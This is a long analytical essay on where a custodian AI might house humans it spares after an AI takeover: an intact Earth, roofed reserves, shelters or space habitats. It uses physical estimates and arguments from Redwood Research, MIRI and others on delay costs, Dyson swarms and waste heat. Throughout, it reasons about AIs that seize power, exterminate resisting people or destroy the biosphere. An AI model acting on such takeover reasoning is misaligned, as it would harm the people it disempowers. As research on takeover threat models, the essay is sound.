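# Keeping spared humans on Earth or moving them to space habitats and reserves

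## Where spared humans could live, and how the cost is counted

An AI takeover is an event in which AI systems acting against their developers' intentions seize effectively all power, rather than buying it from people in deals that the AIs then honour. This is roughly the definition in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control. Such an AI might let some or all people live. It could leave them on a still-habitable Earth, or it could put them in sealed refuges or settlements in space and use the planet for something else. "Spared humans" are the people left alive, and the "custodian AI" is the AI, or group of AIs, that decides where and how they live.

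Writers disagree about whether any AI would spare people. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think it overwhelmingly more likely that AI kills everyone, as they write in *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, a web page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Redwood Research puts the chance of extinction after an AI takeover at about 25%. Few of these writers have asked where the survivors would live. Soares says in *But why would the AI kill us?* that humanity might get a small future in an alien zoo, or even a star if it is lucky, but that he hasn't tried much to think about the specifics.

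### The places

Older lists of possible futures mostly sort them by who rules. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises twelve from physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*, including one in which an AI runs society under strict rules and most people approve. Sorting futures by where humans live gives a shorter list.

The first option is the whole Earth with a working biosphere, meaning all life on the planet and the air, water and soil it maintains. The custodian AI would do its heavy industry elsewhere or limit it to what the climate can tolerate. *The Conservation Ethic in AI 2040* quotes a similar arrangement from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a recommended plan for governments rather than a takeover story, in which 99% of the world becomes historic and nature preserves while most industry moves to space. People could stay in their own homes, but they might still have no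 say in how the planet is run and no way to leave it.

The next option is a reserve on an otherwise industrial Earth, a bounded territory that its inhabitants may not freely leave. Because air and oceans circulate, factory emissions would reach a reserve under the open sky. The custodian AI would have to either keep the entire planet's climate tolerable, which would remove much of the saving over the first option, or put a roof over the reserve.

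A roofed reserve begins to resemble a shelter, a minimal sealed refuge where people survive while the environment outside is destroyed. Redwood Research describes an AI that boils the oceans and wrecks the biosphere while keeping humans alive in such a shelter. The inhabitants would still be on Earth and have its gravity, but they would have almost nothing else of the planet.

Domes would house people off Earth in sealed, pressurised living areas on the surface of a moon or another planet, in practice the Moon or Mars. Local rock can serve as building material and radiation shielding. Builders cannot change the low gravity, which is about a sixth of Earth's on the Moon and a little under two fifths on Mars.

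Spared humans could live in rotating habitats, sealed settlements in space that spin so that the floor pushes on people as gravity would. The best-known design, from a 1975 NASA summer study at Stanford University, is a ring about 1.8 kilometres across for 10,000 residents. Housing everyone now alive would take about 830,000 such rings. The physicist Gerard O'Neill proposed much larger cylinders, 32 kilometres long, which work in pairs.

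An AI could use fewer resources and still preserve something of people by uploading them, which means running copies of their brains on computers, or by putting them in frozen storage. *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, from the same site as Yudkowsky and Soares's other page, mentions brains kept in amber. The comparison excludes uploading and storage because neither leaves a community living in a place.

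Redwood Research ranks preserving Earth as more expensive than merely keeping physical humans alive. A bare shelter for a few thousand people is surely cheaper than preserving a living planet, but whether comfortable habitats for billions would also be cheaper depends on several things the ranking doesn't specify.

### What changes the answer

The number of people matters most, because the options scale differently. Every extra resident of a rotating habitat needs more floor, air and shielding. Keeping Earth working takes nearly the same resources for five thousand inhabitants as for all 8.3 billion, so it looks wasteful for a small group of survivors and much less so for everybody. Forecasters disagree about which case is likelier. Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, expects either relatively few deaths or outright extinction, which would leave the custodian AI with billions of people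 to house or none. Redwood Research estimates that about half of all people would die on average, and gives more weight to the outcomes in between.

The resources needed also depend on the standard of living. A human body runs on about 100 watts. Humanity uses something like 14 times that per person, and a life with forests, travel and room for grandchildren would need more land, machinery or both. An estimate that leaves out the standard of living is close to meaningless, because "keeping humans alive" covers everything from a bunk in a shelter to a better life than most people have now.

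Guarding people also takes resources. Soares argues that humans left alone might build a second superintelligence, and that watching them well enough to prevent it would be harder than getting rid of them. A commenter on his essay replies that even several superintelligent guards per person would use little energy compared with the people's own bodies. If guarding is as hard as Soares says, a custodian AI has a reason to prefer small enclosed places to an open planet, but if the commenter is right, security hardly affects the choice.

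How much an AI gives up by keeping humans on Earth, and whether it can move them, both depend on how far it has expanded. Just after a takeover, its mines, factories and power stations are all on Earth, so every limit that protects the biosphere holds back its whole economy. It also has no space habitats to move anyone into. Later, when its machinery is spread across the solar system, Earth is a small part of what it holds, and moving billions of people may have become practical. But Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argues in a reply to Soares that the by-products of fast industrial growth would ruin the human habitat well before anyone needed to worry about an AI enclosing the Sun. He adds that rivalry makes this worse, because an AI at war with its peers could gain a great deal by growing a few days faster, even where a few days make no difference to AIs as a whole. So a custodian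 AI that plans to house people in space must still keep them alive somewhere while it builds the habitats.

An AI that keeps Earth intact can still take it apart a thousand years later, but it could not fully reverse that step. It could perhaps assemble another planet of the same size, but the species, soils and cities would be lost unless it had kept copies, and the people who lived there might not regard copies as the same thing. Moving people out and leaving the planet idle is an intermediate option, since they could still go back. This difference in reversibility favours keeping Earth for as long as the custodian AI is unsure what it will want, provided that it gives up little by waiting.

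### Matter, energy and time

The quantities in this section are too large to write out conveniently, so they are given as powers of ten. The raised number is the number of zeros after the 1, so 10³ is a thousand, 10⁹ is a billion, and 10²⁴ is a 1 followed by 24 zeros. A minus sign before the raised number makes a fraction, so 10⁻⁹ is one billionth. Adding one to the raised number multiplies the quantity by ten, so 10²⁶ is a billion times larger than 10¹⁷.

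Matter is the simplest measure. Earth's mass is 6.0 × 10²⁴ kilograms. Astronomers can measure the product of this mass and the gravitational constant more precisely than the mass itself, so the International Astronomical Union set a standard value for the product in a resolution (IAU, 2015). Dividing that value by the constant gives a mass of 5.97 × 10²⁴ kilograms. An older NASA planet profile, *Earth*, lists 5.98 × 10²⁴.

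Very little of Earth's mass affects anyone's life directly. The air and water together come to about 1.4 × 10²¹ kilograms, less than a four-thousandth of the total. Nearly all the rest is rock and metal that people never see and that is useful to them mainly for its gravity. A rotating habitat replaces that gravity with spin, so the natural way to compare the two is by mass per person, which is the mass of a habitat, including shielding, divided by the number of its inhabitants.

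The Sun emits 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts (joules per second) in all directions. At Earth's distance, d, that light is spread over a sphere of area 4πd², and Earth intercepts a disc of area πR², where R is Earth's radius. Earth's share is therefore πR² divided by 4πd², or (R/2d)². With R at 6,378 kilometres and d at 149.6 million kilometres, this is 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, a little under half a billionth. Yudkowsky uses the same figure in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for the share of sunlight given up by leaving a gap for Earth.

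| Quantity | Total | Divided among 8.3 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| Earth's mass | 6.0 × 10²⁴ kg | 7.2 × 10¹⁴ kg |
| Earth's air and water | 1.4 × 10²¹ kg | 1.7 × 10¹¹ kg |
| The Sun's output | 3.8 × 10²⁶ W | 4.6 × 10¹⁶ W |
| Sunlight that Earth intercepts | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ W | 2.1 × 10⁷ W |
| Energy that humanity uses | 1.2 × 10¹³ W | 1.4 × 10³ W |

The gap would be in a Dyson swarm, a very large set of solar collectors around the Sun that captures much of its light, named after the physicist Freeman Dyson. *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023) treats separate collectors as more likely than the solid shell often pictured in popular accounts, and calculates how much light they catch if they drift in front of one another at random. Let τ be the total area of the collectors divided by the area of the sphere on which they orbit. The swarm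 then catches a fraction 1 − e^(−τ) of the light, where e is about 2.718. Enough collectors to cover the sphere once (τ = 1) catch 63%, and three times as many catch 95%. If they orbit closer to the Sun than Earth does, and nobody keeps a gap open, Earth gets only the remaining light.

Any use of energy also produces waste heat, which must radiate away. A planet can lose this heat only from its surface, which radiates faster only by getting hotter. Because machines on Earth share that surface with people, their waste heat limits how much industry and how many living things the planet can hold together, however much fuel is available. Machines in open space can spread out more radiators instead.

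Time is the least intuitive of the three. The expansion of space is speeding up, so distant galaxies are moving out of reach. The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) defines the event horizon as the distance that light can travel from now until the end of the universe, and notes that it exists only if the expansion accelerates. The reachable universe consists of the galaxies that a probe leaving now could still reach. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) estimates that, for a probe travelling at close to the speed of light, this is about 20 billion galaxies, within 16.5 billion light years. Around three galaxies are lost each year, or one part in 5 billion. Slower probes can reach a much smaller volume (a thousandth as much at a tenth of the speed of light), but the proportion lost to each year of waiting hardly changes. Ord warns that these figures depend on the standard model of cosmology,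 which some evidence now calls into doubt.

The delay cost is what an AI loses because sparing humans makes its expansion start later or go more slowly. On Ord's figures, a year's delay loses 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ of everything reachable. That share can't be compared directly with the 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of sunlight that falls on Earth, which is a share of the Sun's output alone. Ord estimates the starlight of the whole reachable universe at 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts, and the sunlight falling on Earth is about 4 × 10⁻³⁰ of that. A year's delay is therefore a larger loss than Earth's sunlight by a factor of nearly 10²⁰. For an AI that never means to leave the solar system, the sunlight would be the larger loss, since delay would lose it no galaxies and the sunlight would be a real, if tiny, part of its energy supply.

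It also matters whether an AI thinks in proportions or absolute amounts, since three galaxies a year is a tiny share but still an enormous amount. *I think there's a fallacy in going from "slight caring"*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, centers on the possibility that an AI might mildly prefer that Earth survive but still give it up because its desire for even one more galaxy is stronger. A low percentage shows that sparing Earth would use little of what the AI has, but not that the AI would choose to do it.

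### What the evidence can show

No one has observed a custodian AI, so all the evidence is indirect. Theoretical arguments can show what follows if an AI has certain goals, but they are weakest on which goals it would have. Physical estimates are firmer because sunlight, mass and waste heat obey the same laws whoever is in charge, though how fast an AI could build is guesswork. Engineering designs for habitats give actual tonnages per resident, but they were made for human builders and budgets, and nobody has built a settlement on that scale.

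Evidence about the people themselves comes more directly from real life. Experiments with sealed ecosystems and isolated crews show how air supplies and tempers hold up in practice, but they involve small groups of volunteers who know when they will get out. Histories of displaced or confined communities cover whole populations who had no choice, and effects that reach their grandchildren. In those cases, however, humans gave the orders and the communities stayed on Earth.

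Animals in zoos and fenced reserves are the closest match to spared humans in one respect, which is that their keepers have nearly total power over them. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, call it wishful thinking to infer from human conservation that AIs would preserve people, and say an AI with such an urge might alter the humans it kept. This is a good objection to using zoos as a guide to the keeper's motives, but a weaker one to using them to learn what enclosure does to the creatures inside. The problem with that second use is that an animal, unlike a human, cannot know that it once had a country or that someone took it away.

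Evidence about what people would lose by leaving Earth has to come from philosophy and surveys, including research on place attachment, the emotional and practical bond between people and a particular place. Philosophers can separate the loss of a home from the loss of the freedom to leave it, although most real cases involve both. Surveys can record how much people say they would mind, but the respondents have not had to leave home.

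## Theoretical arguments about what delay would cost an AI

In his September 2025 notes for Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt estimates that preserving Earth would take more of an AI's resources than sheltering people. He guesses that preserving Earth would take less than a billionth of all the resources the AI could ever reach, while uploading people, the option that requires the least, might take about a trillionth.

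Those shares depend on guesses about how long the AI would be delayed. In the discussion below the post, Greenblatt estimates that moving people into shelters would delay the AI's expansion by less than a year, and probably by less than a month. He estimates that sparing Earth, which means doing more of the industrial growth in space, would delay it by less than three years, and probably by less than one. Giving humans a whole star a few decades later would use far less than 10⁻²⁰ of the total. He describes the notes as low-effort and doesn't show how he estimated the delays.

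Christiano had given similar numbers earlier, in his reply to Soares. He guessed that killing humans would gain an AI between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion of its resources, and that keeping Earth liveable would delay it by closer to a month than a year. He added that anyone who expects AI to improve explosively should expect a delay of hours or days. Greenblatt agrees that the share of resources is minute, but his estimate of a month's delay covers only sheltering humans, not keeping Earth liveable.

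### Turning delay into galaxies

Ord's yearly loss of one part in 5 billion follows from the size of the reachable universe. Its edge is 16.5 billion light years away and moves inward by about one light year every year. Because a sphere's volume grows with the cube of its radius, the fraction of volume lost each year is three times the fraction of radius lost, which gives 3 ÷ 16.5 billion, or 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰.

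The number of galaxies lost to delay depends on how many are counted as reachable. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) count only bright galaxies and assume that probes coast after launch, losing speed as space expands. They find that a probe launched at 99% of the speed of light could reach 4.1 billion galaxies, while Ord estimates that light itself could reach 20 billion. The table uses Ord's estimate of three galaxies lost a year and applies his annual loss rate of one part in 5 billion to Armstrong and Sandberg's total.

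| Delay | Share of the reachable universe lost | Galaxies lost (Ord) | Galaxies lost (Armstrong and Sandberg's total) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| One year | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 3 | 0.8 |
| Three years | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 9 | 2.5 |

The fractions of a galaxy are averages. Galaxies drop out of reach in bound groups and clusters, so the AI would lose none in most months and occasionally lose many at once. Slower probes would reduce the average loss further. Armstrong and Sandberg find only 116 million galaxies within reach of probes travelling at half the speed of light. An AI with such probes would lose about one galaxy every forty years.

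Greenblatt's figures are consistent with this calculation. An AI that delayed for five years would lose a billionth of the reachable universe, so his three-year limit for Earth does keep the loss below a billionth. A loss of a trillionth corresponds to a delay of a little less than two days.

The delays he thinks probable are a year for sparing Earth and a month for shelters, a ratio of about twelve. His outer limits, three years and one year, give a ratio of only three, and the widest pairing, three years against one month, gives thirty-six. All of these delays are upper limits, so the ratios are uncertain, but the largest his numbers support is roughly in the low tens.

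An AI could lose more from delay than from giving up whole stars, let alone Earth's sunlight. Ord puts the number of stars in the reachable universe at between 10²¹ and 10²³. Even at the lower number, a month's delay is equivalent to losing 17 billion stars, and a patient AI that gives up the Sun forever loses about as much as it would by pausing for a sixth of a millisecond. Earth's mass, as a share of the mass of those stars, is equivalent to a delay of roughly a nanosecond. Christiano called the energy an AI could gain by burning the biosphere a rounding error. So the resources spared humans use later hardly matter to an AI with ambitions on this scale, as long as the humans don't delay its start.

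These arguments assume that the expansion of space keeps accelerating. Ord expects roughly the same limits if dark energy, which drives the acceleration, differs modestly from the standard model. If the acceleration stopped altogether, galaxies would no longer become permanently unreachable, and the main loss from a year's delay would be a year of unused starlight.

### Growing first and moving people later

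Armstrong and Sandberg studied how hard it would be for a civilisation to send self-copying probes to every galaxy it can reach. In their plan, machines take Mercury apart to build a Dyson swarm, starting with one square kilometre of solar panels on the planet's surface. A tenth of the power launches material into space, half of the material is usable for collectors, and each batch takes five years to process and put into orbit, where the collectors send back more power. Because each batch speeds up the next, the machines take Mercury apart in only 31 years, and they remove most of it in the last four. Launching the probes then takes at most six hours of the swarm's output, if each self-copying payload weighs 30 grams.

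Industrial growth therefore takes up nearly all the time before launch, and in this plan none of it has to happen on Earth. The finished swarm covers about 4.2 × 10²² square metres. Reaching that size from the original square kilometre takes 55 doublings, or one every seven months on average.

Doubling time also gives a rough estimate of the delay from keeping heavy industry off Earth. If starting in space leaves the AI with 1/k of the machinery it would have had on the ground, and its industry doubles every T months, it needs log₂ k doublings to catch up, which takes T × log₂ k months. At seven months per doubling, starting with a tenth of the machinery means a delay of just under two years, and starting with a fortieth means a delay of about three.

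At that pace Greenblatt's limit of three years looks optimistic, because a first outpost on the Moon would surely be less than one-fortieth the size of the industry an AI could build on Earth. But Armstrong and Sandberg deliberately chose cautious assumptions. If the AI's industry doubled every month, it would double 36 times in three years, enough to make up for almost any difference in starting size. The AI could also use factories on Earth to build and launch its first space industry, to the extent that waste heat allows.

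A commenter in the Redwood Research thread objected that starting from the Moon and then Mercury would cause delays that are hard to avoid. Greenblatt then proposed a way around them. In his plan, the AI grows its industry on Earth at full speed until it can build shelters for everybody, then builds them. If environmental damage would start killing people before they are inside, the AI pauses growth until the move is finished. Afterwards it resumes growing, and it can improve the shelters as it gets richer.

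Only the pause would delay the AI much, and a month's pause delays it by a month however fast the industry was growing before. The length of the pause depends on whether the AI can build shelters before the damage that makes them necessary. If it can, it might finish them while its factories keep running. If the damage comes first, the AI must slow down before it has anywhere to put people, and Greenblatt's figure of one month looks too low.

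To shelter 8.3 billion people in a month, the AI would have to take in about 3,200 every second. Over a year, the rate would fall to about 260 a second. Shelters close to where people already live would make this easier, and sheltering only a few thousand survivors would take a negligible amount of time. Moving people into orbit is much harder because each of them would also need a launch. The plan would therefore shelter people on Earth quickly and perhaps move them into space much later.

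Relocation also requires people to cooperate or be unable to resist. Levin expects that humans who saw the oceans about to boil would fight desperately, and that an AI would exterminate them to remove the threat. An AI that already holds effectively all power might not need to worry about resistance. Still, leaving people in their homes avoids the fight, a benefit that the delay figures don't include.

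### Small shares and whole galaxies

Greenblatt's argument works for an AI that judges a cost by its share of total resources. The commenter who objected that a billionth of the reachable universe is still whole galaxies gives the example of a shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents. This shopper spends the whole fruit budget on peaches rather than putting 1% of it toward apples.

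Greenblatt replies that the shopper has a slight preference, whereas he means a willingness to set aside a billionth or a trillionth of one's resources, even after learning that one is extremely rich. He points out that people do have such motives, and thinks even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. Another commenter answers that this is a human insensitivity to scale, which an advanced mind is unlikely to share because it would damage the mind's other abilities. Neither side has evidence from an AI anywhere near this powerful.

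Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, judges delay by the share lost, which is so small each year that he sees no reason to rush, though he is writing about what humanity should do. In his paper on cosmic limits, he adds that a year's wait makes up for the loss if it raises the speed of the probes, or the chance that the project succeeds, by one part in 5 billion. That holds even for an AI that values every galaxy equally. An AI with any doubt about its probes may want to wait for its own reasons, and it would give up little more by keeping humans alive in the meantime. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a LessWrong post, describes a similar wait, in which the first human-level AIs put off building superintelligence, perhaps for decades, until they know how to do it safely.

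An AI that valued even one galaxy more than humanity would refuse a delay of a month as well as a year, so the objection is an argument against sparing anyone at all. The exception is an AI that would give up a tenth of a galaxy but not a whole one. By Armstrong and Sandberg's total, that AI would build the shelters but not preserve Earth.

Another commenter in the thread estimates how much computing an AI would give up to keep one person alive, based on the matter that person needs. If a kilogram of ideal computer can do 10³⁵ operations a second, and a minimally comfortable person needs 100 times their own weight in equipment and supplies, or about 8 tonnes, then each second of that person's life displaces about 10³⁹ operations. The commenter equates that with 3 billion years of work by all existing computers. Eight tonnes each for everyone alive comes to about 7 × 10¹³ kilograms, and Earth's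 mass is 90 billion times that, so keeping people on Earth would use far more matter than housing them in shelters. The ratio between Earth and shelters is therefore modest only if the AI measures its loss in time rather than in matter.

In an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky argues against expecting generosity from an AI by comparing the gap it would have to leave in its Dyson swarm to $77 of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion. He observes that Arnault won't send anyone $77 merely because he is rich. On the same scale, a delay of one month would cost Arnault about $3, one year $34 and three years $102.

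Yudkowsky argued against the claim that AIs will leave Earth alone because the solar system is large. He later explained that the billionaire Bernard Arnault could easily spend $77 on an expensive cookie, but whether he does depends almost entirely on whether he wants to, and very little on his wealth. He is right, and this counts against an indifferent AI sparing anybody, but much less against an AI that wants people to live. Yudkowsky notes that 800 gigawatts, a fraction of the sunlight falling on Earth, would keep every human body running if something wanted to do so. Soares makes the same argument in an essay he wrote to explain why an AI that truly didn't care would kill everyone.

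Christiano answers that minds tend to care slightly about many things. He estimates that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that most people and societies would spend far more than that on various odd goals, including kindness to fictional characters. At that rate, a month's delay would cost humanity about $1,700 a year, and a three-year delay about $60,000 a year. A commenter on *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* gives the real example of Jeff Bezos paying to raise Apollo 11's rocket engines from the seabed, but draws a gloomy point from it, because the world got old engines and had no say in the choice.

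An AI might also care just as much about countless other things as it does about humans, so that even a small share of resources for each would add up to more than it has. This objection, from the Redwood Research thread, is a good one, but it weakens the case for shelters more than the case for leaving humans on Earth. A single year of restraint protects everything on the planet at once, from whales to cathedrals, whereas an AI that cleared the planet would have to move or record each of them separately. Another commenter notes that if the AI cared about whales and chimpanzees as much as people, protecting humans could take far more resources overall. Greenblatt's ranking might then reverse, with keeping humans on Earth requiring fewer resources than moving them to shelters.

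An AI might also have a weak desire to make Earth more beautiful or more productive in ways that would kill its inhabitants. Greenblatt replies that it could still keep the humans alive using few resources, even if it did something destructive with the planet. Soares doubts that the humans would survive. He thinks an AI is moderately likely to care a little about something similar to humans, but he expects it to build an improved imitation instead of keeping the originals.

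Greenblatt later estimated a roughly 35% chance that AIs would care enough about keeping humans alive to spend more than one part in 10 billion of their resources on it without outside payment. One part in 10 billion corresponds to a six-month delay. An AI at that level would accept a month's delay to move people off Earth but not a year's delay to leave them on Earth. Few AIs would fall between those two delays, though, if the strength of their caring could vary by many powers of ten, because the delays differ only by a factor of 12. An AI willing to spend a thousandth of its resources could wait 5 million years.

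For most AIs that care about humans at all, the choice between Earth and shelters would depend more on what they care about than on how much they care. An AI that only wants humans to exist will move them to shelters, even if this saves it very little. One that wants to respect people's wishes has a reason to give up more so that they can stay on Earth, and Greenblatt expects that much of the effort to keep humans alive would come from a motive like this.

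### Impatience, rivals and nearby matter

Greenblatt acknowledges that a slight motive may not be enough if the AI is impatient. Suppose an AI discounts future value at a rate r per year. Delaying its programme by t years then loses a fraction 1 − e^(−rt) of the value. At 1% a year, a month's delay loses 0.08%, a year's delay 1% and three years' delay 3%. The loss from a year's delay is 50 million times larger than the loss from receding galaxies. Greenblatt worries about AIs for which a month's delay loses much more than one part in a million of the value, and a discount rate of about 0.001% a year is enough to make the loss one part in a million.

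He replies that impatient AIs are less likely to take over, because much of what they want would lose its value before they won, and because they would be more willing to accept a deal with humans. That doesn't help the people living under such a takeover. The more impatient an AI is, the more it gives up under every option for sparing them, and keeping them on Earth is the first option to exceed what it would accept. At a 1% discount rate, the AI that would give up a thousandth of its resources could still spend a month moving people, but not a year.

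The difference between the options is much larger if the AI has a rival. An AI that pauses for t months while its rival doubles every T months falls behind by a factor of 2^(t/T). If industry doubles monthly, a month's pause halves the AI's size relative to its rival. A year's pause reduces it by a factor of 4,096, and the AI would then probably lose a war. An AI with such a rival might just manage to provide the shelters, but it could hardly spare Earth and still compete.

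Rival AIs could agree to pause together, in which case each would lose only the share of cosmic resources lost to delay. Greenblatt counts the race as an exception only if they fail to coordinate. Christiano thinks this kind of conflict is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. Soares doubts there would be long fights over resources, because he expects a single AI to gain a decisive lead quickly. If he is right, the race would give an AI little reason to destroy Earth, although he thinks an indifferent winner would destroy it anyway.

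Some AIs might want matter close to Earth more than matter elsewhere. Greenblatt explicitly excludes them from his claim that an AI would lose almost nothing by giving up a star. Christiano gives the example of an AI that cares about turning Earth itself into a giant data centre. An impatient AI would also favour nearby matter, since at a 1% discount rate anything that takes thousands of years to reach is worth next to nothing, which leaves it little of value outside the solar system. Earth then looks valuable because it has 18 times the mass of Mercury, and Armstrong and Sandberg describe machines that turn Mercury into an entire Dyson swarm. This is the only objection that is almost wholly about sparing the planet rather than its people, because the AI could house people elsewhere with a small part of the material it gained.

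Greenblatt also allows that an AI might mildly want humans to live but neglect to protect them, much as human organisations rarely do small, cheap jobs unrelated to their main work. He thinks this unlikely in an AI that is managing a vast industrial expansion. If it did happen, the AI would neither build shelters nor hold back its industry on Earth.

### Restoring a destroyed Earth

In an open letter that updates one James Miller and colleagues wrote in 2023, Chakrabarti (2025) asks future AIs to spare humanity. He argues that an AI that destroyed the biosphere might be able to bring it back, but that this would probably take a lot of resources, and that preserving the biosphere might take fewer resources than eliminating and resurrecting it. He also argues from option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open, because an AI that plans to turn whole planets into computers should expect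 to learn a great deal.

A patient AI, however, would probably lose less by rebuilding Earth later than by waiting a year at the start. A year's delay at the start loses 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ of everything it could reach. Once it has spread, it could devote one star's entire output to rebuilding Earth for as long as the job took, using at most 10⁻²¹ of its resources. On these figures, a year of waiting loses about 200 billion times as much as restoration would use, provided that the AI knows what to rebuild.

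In the comments on *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, its author suggests that an AI might give up least by digitising everyone, letting industry grow at once, and uploading or physically reconstructing people when it is more convenient. An AI willing to give up even less might keep only genetic data and cultural archives and restart humanity from those, which would kill everyone now alive. A commenter in the Redwood Research thread argues that option value also counts against preservation. If the AI hopes to trade with other civilisations, stored copies would appeal to more kinds of buyer than a living planet, and the AI could still rebuild the solar system for a buyer who wanted it.

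The AI could not later recover information that it never recorded. Let p be the chance that it will one day want something about Earth that it failed to record, and V the value of that thing as a share of all its resources. Waiting a year is worthwhile if p × V is greater than 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. If V is one millionth, p only has to exceed one in 5,000. The AI could record the planet first, but that would also take time. Greenblatt thinks that rounding people up for scanning would take about as long as rounding them up for shelters. Recording every species, soil and reef would presumably take longer, and could use up much of the year that the AI hoped to save.

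The argument from option value weakens as the AI finishes learning what it wants to know. Chakrabarti also argues that resurrected humans would be much less inclined to trust the AI, and this argument doesn't weaken as the AI learns. Alien civilisations might also be able to tell survivors from recently created replacements, and judge the AI accordingly. Both points are reasons not to kill people, but they give the AI less reason to protect Earth itself, since people it had moved into shelters would still be survivors.

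## Physical estimates of the cost of keeping Earth habitable

Physics limits how much industry Earth can hold, and how close to the planet a Dyson swarm can operate, before the heat kills people. It can't settle Redwood Research's guesses about delay, because those also depend on how fast an AI would build, which physics can't determine. An AI that spares Earth also gives up the planet's rock and a little sunlight, but these losses matter much less.

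### Earth as raw material

Earth contains about half the rock and metal in the four inner planets. To use all of it, an AI would have to lift each layer of the planet against the gravity of everything beneath it. For a uniform sphere of mass M and radius R, this takes 3GM²/5R of energy, where G is the gravitational constant. For Earth that comes to 2.2 × 10³² joules, which is about what the Sun emits in a week. The true figure is slightly higher because Earth's densest material lies deepest.

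An AI would have the Sun's whole output only after building a complete swarm. With just the sunlight that falls on Earth, it would take 42 million years to collect enough energy to take the planet apart. Mercury, which Armstrong and Sandberg chose, is a far better place to start. Taking it apart needs about 80 minutes of the Sun's output and a seventh as much energy per kilogram as Earth.

Extra matter also becomes less useful as the swarm grows. *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* estimates that a shell one centimetre thick at Earth's distance from the Sun would take roughly the mass of the Earth, but solar cells can be fifty times thinner. For an ideal shell that catches all the light, doubling the mass increases the rate of computing by only about 20%.

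*Making Habitable Worlds* (2023) recounts Freeman Dyson's idea of spreading Jupiter's mass into a shell two or three metres thick. Jupiter is 318 times as massive as Earth, but it is mostly hydrogen and helium, which are poor building materials. An AI that needed more rock could use Venus, which is uninhabited and has about 80% of Earth's mass. So Earth's mass is worth little to an AI at first. Sparing Earth would be a real sacrifice if the AI eventually wanted all the mass in the inner solar system, but it could put off that decision for a very long time.

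### A gap for sunlight

The gap of 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ in MIRI's essay is a minimum, because it treats the Sun as a point. The Sun is 109 times as wide as Earth, so the light that reaches Earth travels through a cone that narrows from the Sun's width to Earth's. For people to see the whole Sun through a swarm at Mercury's distance, the AI would have to keep open a hole about 850,000 kilometres across. One part in 75,000 of the Sun's light would escape through it, about 30,000 times Earth's share. The AI would lose less light with collectors that let through only the light heading for Earth. Every orbit around the Sun crosses the plane of Earth's orbit twice, so collectors would repeatedly drift into the hole and have to turn edge-on as they passed.

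The swarm's heat is a bigger problem than the light it blocks. A swarm can't store much of the energy it collects, so unless it beams power away, it must radiate nearly all of it as infrared. If a complete swarm inside Earth's orbit had no gap, Earth would stay warm because it would receive about as much power as it does now, but it would be dark, with no light that plants can use.

A gap in the swarm would let sunlight reach Earth but wouldn't remove the swarm's infrared. Averaged over its surface, Earth absorbs about 240 watts per square metre of sunlight. It would also absorb nearly all of the swarm's infrared, another 340 watts per square metre, bringing the total absorbed to 2.4 times today's level. If the greenhouse effect stayed the same, the surface would warm by about 70 kelvin (K), or 70 degrees Celsius.

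The AI could fix this by placing a screen between Earth and the swarm to block the infrared, with a hole in the middle for direct sunlight. The screen would have to be about 1.3 million kilometres across if it were 1.5 million kilometres from Earth, where a spacecraft can stay in line with Earth and the Sun fairly easily. If it were made of film weighing 10 grams per square metre, it would use less than a ten-millionth of Mercury's mass. The collectors could instead point their radiators away from the plane of Earth's orbit. Either solution would use very little of the AI's resources, but would require more than leaving a hole in the swarm.

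### Heat from industry on Earth

Before it has a swarm, the AI has to deal with the heat from its own factories and computers. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026) argues that waste heat rises in strict proportion to the scale and speed of computation. More efficient chips would let an AI compute more with each joule, but all the energy they used would still become heat.

Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, calculate how far such heating can go before a planet like Earth stops being habitable. They set the heat coming in equal to the heat going out:

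S(1 − A)/4 + Q = kσT⁴

Here S is the sunlight arriving at Earth's distance from the Sun (about 1,360 watts per square metre), A is the share the planet reflects (0.3), and Q is waste heat per square metre of the planet's surface. T is the surface temperature in kelvins, σ is a physical constant (5.67 × 10⁻⁸), and k is the effective share of the surface's radiation that escapes through the atmosphere. Earth's average surface temperature is 288 K, or 15°C, which makes k about 0.61.

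Humanity's energy use now adds 0.04 watts of heat per square metre of Earth's surface, compared with 2.7 from the greenhouse gases humanity has released. The 0.04 figure corresponds to a total of about 2 × 10¹³ watts, which is more than the energy people use because it includes heat lost in power stations and engines.

Balbi and Lingam take two temperatures as danger points. At 6 K of warming, ecological models that include how species depend on one another suggest that biodiversity would collapse worldwide. At about 330 K, or 42 K of warming, so much water vapour rises into the upper atmosphere that the planet can gradually lose its water. Warming of only 10 to 12 K could make large parts of Earth too hot for humans and most other mammals. The table gives the equation's solution for each danger point, and for 1 K of warming as a comparison. The last two columns show how long an industry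 that starts at humanity's present energy use would take to reach each level of warming.

| Warming | Waste heat (W/m²) | Multiple of present energy use | Growing 1% a year | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 K | 3.3 | 80 | 440 years | 3.7 years |
| 6 K | 20 | 500 | 630 years | 5.2 years |
| 42 K | 172 | 4,300 | 840 years | 7 years |

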